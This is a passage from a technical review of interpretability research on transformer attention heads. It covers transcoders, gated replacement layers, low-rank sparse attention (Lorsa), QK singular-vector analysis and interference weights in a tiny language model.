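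The argument rests on an intuition about what counts as one function, not on an experiment. A token's content can affect attention more than a head's kernel does. In the earlier example, a local head gave "sap" 96% of its attention. A broad head whose kernel shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens would still give "sap" about 50%, so the local and broad heads could both write part of the same information about it.

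The transcoder results are based on reconstruction error, and they don't directly contradict Gibson either. A feature that mixes several heads might mix only heads with similar kernels, as the induction features probably do. Features that attend to the current token and negatively to the previous one may not be counterexamples, even though they combine two positions. The identity pattern can supply the current token, so such a feature may need only one previous-token head.

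Much of this could be settled by training a transcoder whose features can combine heads only within groups that have similar kernels, then comparing it with an unrestricted one. If Gibson is right, the restricted version should perform almost as well. Jermyn and colleagues compared only one head with all heads, not groups of heads.

### Replacing the layer with more heads

If a layer squeezes many functions into few heads, a wider layer might give each function its own head. In 2023, the researchers who proposed gated attention blocks tested this idea on small models trained on conflicting skip-trigrams, such as "0 … 1, then 6" and "0 … 2, then 7". They trained a new layer with twice as many heads to reproduce the old layer's output.

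Each new head has a gate for every pair of positions. The head computes a short vector at each of the two positions, takes their dot product and limits it to between 0 and 1. It then multiplies its attention weight by the result. A 0.6-norm penalty discourages opening several heads' gates for the same pair. The penalty is 1.59 for two half-open gates and 1 for one fully open gate, which pushes training toward using a single head.

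In the main experiment, the original model had four heads and five skip-trigrams. Four of the skip-trigrams each depended on a single head, in the sense that the model still gave the right answer after the researchers removed any combination of the other heads. The fifth depended on all four heads. In the gated layer, each of the five skip-trigrams depended on one head. The method also worked on two other trained models and on models with hand-written weights.

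Besides the pair task, whose heads usually attend to different tokens, one commenter listed two cases that the penalty would miss:

- A model can spread a function over heads in different layers, while the penalty compares only heads within a layer.
- Some information may be too wide for one head. Suppose task A needs heads 1 and 2, task B needs heads 2 and 3, and task C needs heads 3 and 1. Six heads could give each task its own pair, but two gates would still open each time, so the penalty is the same as before.

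Another problem is that the new layer only has to match the old layer's output, so it may use a different algorithm. For example, the old layer might make some answers more likely with one head and cancel that effect with another, while a gated layer could make the same predictions by giving each skip-trigram its own head. The researchers did not investigate how their original models worked or test the method on a language model.

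### Thousands of narrow heads

Jermyn and colleagues also tried to train a wide replacement layer for a language model. Some of its heads carried out specific skip-trigrams or induction, but the results were messy and training was difficult. Zhengfu He and colleagues got further with low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). A Lorsa head's OV circuit has only one dimension, so the head reads from one direction of the residual stream and writes to one direction. At each position, only the heads with the largest activations write anything.

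| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

He and colleagues found narrower versions of many known heads, including heads for induction, copy suppression and acronyms. One Lorsa head in Pythia does induction only for the word "you". For example, it responds at "thank" if "thank you" occurred earlier. Two of Pythia's original heads contribute almost equally to this Lorsa head.

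In Llama, several Lorsa heads can together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so the heads together narrow the candidates to one, as in the Colosseum example.

He and colleagues estimate that about 25% of the Lorsa heads are spread over several original heads. This supports the hypothesis, but it also suggests that most Lorsa heads can be explained without it. The 25% may also include ordinary redundancy. The two original heads behind the "you" head both do induction, so each may perform the whole function on its own.

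The method doesn't yet separate attention completely. Performance fell when He and colleagues made the QK circuits narrower, so they kept them at full width and let groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share one circuit. Such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head whose output dimensions are mostly switched off. Most Lorsa heads also stay inactive. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) may help explain this. It finds that the combined output of a layer's heads has a low-rank structure, so Lorsa heads that point in directions the output seldom takes would rarely be active.

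He and colleagues used a language model to score the interpretability of Lorsa heads and sparse autoencoder features. Lorsa scored higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. Lorsa's main advantage is that each Lorsa head has an attention pattern, whereas an autoencoder feature can receive its value from a different mix of attention heads on every text.

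Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, and these parts need not follow the boundaries between heads. According to Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters*, the method can apply to attention layers and MLPs, and earlier work used it to identify induction heads in a toy transformer. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further to make its attention sparse. The resulting model may be easier to interpret, but an explanation of it need not apply to the original model.

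### Why a head attends where it does

A multi-token transcoder uses the original heads' attention patterns, so we can't use it to explain them. For many features this doesn't matter, but in a multiple-choice question the interesting step is selecting which answer to attend to.

If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the attention score between two positions is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For example, a pair might be "the current token is *thank*" and "the previous token was *thank*". In 2025, Anthropic researchers used these feature interactions to trace attention. This sum can make individual scores interpretable, but it has a term for every pair of active features, so it helps only if a few terms account for most of the score.

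Jermyn and colleagues used a method called QK diagonalization to try to learn a small set of feature pairs, in which each query feature interacts with exactly one key feature. The simplest version, with one dimension per feature, could not match the original attention patterns well without using too many features at once. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the learned features' effect, and some were quite specific, such as induction on surnames. When the researchers trained on several heads at once, about half of the remaining features raised attention scores and half lowered them, with no net benefit.

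Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, take the pairs directly from the weights. Any QK matrix is a sum of simple parts, each with a strength $\sigma_k$, a query direction $u_k$ and a key direction $v_k$. The directions are the matrix's singular vectors. Leaving out the usual division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score is

$$s(n,i) = \sum_k (x_n \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_i)$$

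One toy model had 20 features in ten dimensions and a head trained to attend when one particular feature was present at the query and another at the key. The head's strongest pair of singular vectors aligned with these two features. The same alignment appeared with 20 feature pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions. Training also made the features the head used orthogonal to the others, which reduced interference.

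No one knows a language model's true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested whether only a few terms in the sum matter when a head attends to a token, as should happen if singular vectors match features. They measured how far the attended token's score exceeded the average score of the other tokens. For Pythia-160M heads that complete sentences about two names, one to four terms were typically enough to reach this difference.

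That count can make the sum look simpler than it is. If the terms are 5, 4, −3 and −2, the total is 4 and the first term alone exceeds it, although the other three are not small. A separate measure of sparsity is more convincing. On that measure, a few terms increasingly dominated during training, and the effect disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors.

These results are more encouraging than those from QK diagonalization, but the task was easier. Franco and colleagues examined selected heads and token pairs on one well-studied task, while Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce whole attention patterns on general text. Each set of singular vectors also comes from a single head, so it can separate several functions within that head but not a function that several heads share. Franco and colleagues do not settle how heads coordinate, though they cite evidence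 that some heads have nearly identical singular vectors.

### Useful cancellation and noise

A head that lowers the logit of a likely token might be correcting another head, or the drop might be a side effect of superposition. Olah and colleagues studied one such side effect, interference weights, in toy models. When they trained two models from different random starts, the useful connections were similar in both, but the interference weights were unrelated.

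Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer and four heads. They expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and logits. They measured how helpful each connection was by how much the average loss rose when they removed it.

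One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where "E" should follow the token "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" is to the logit for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only do harm. The model still predicts "E" correctly. The direct path, the attention heads and the MLP each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so it has the highest total.

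Harmful connections were common but weak. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, about 48% lowered the loss on average and about 40% raised it, though many effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total harm was 8% of the total benefit. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the model's output raised the loss, which was 3.38, by only about 0.01.

The same model also contains cancellation that seems useful. One MLP feature detects line breaks in blocks of program code. The attention heads signal that the text is code at both spaces and line breaks, but the direct connections from the space tokens lower the feature's input, so it activates mainly at line breaks. Subtraction narrows a general signal here in the same way as in the two-head skip-trigram model.

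Position affects this feature both directly and through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. When the direct input from position rises by 1, the input through attention falls by about 1. The feature therefore hardly depends on position, even though its largest positive direct inputs come from positions. Mirrored kernels could produce this kind of cancellation, but here it occurs between the direct path and the attention layer, not between two heads.

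Helpfulness can be used to identify noise like "utions", but it doesn't always distinguish useful cancellation from pointless cancellation. Suppose one head adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. In the skip-trigram model, the second head writes nothing when the text contains a 0, so the pair is useful. In an idle pair, both heads always write, and the model would be just as good with both removed. The table gives the average loss for a vocabulary of 12 tokens when half of the texts contain a 0.

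| Heads intact | Skip-trigram pair | Idle pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.28 | 2.48 |
| Only the head that adds | 2.36 | 4.66 |
| Only the head that subtracts | 2.65 | 2.82 |
| Neither | 2.48 | 2.48 |

Removing either head alone raises the loss in both cases, so each head looks helpful even in the idle pair. Only removing both heads distinguishes the cases, because it raises the loss by 1.20 in the skip-trigram model and doesn't change it in the idle pair.

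The opposing heads in Fedorchenko and Alumäe's speech models fall between these cases. Blocking both heads did considerable damage in Gemma, so the pair is useful there. In Ministral, blocking them did very little damage. The two heads may do almost nothing in that model, or other heads may compensate when they are blocked.
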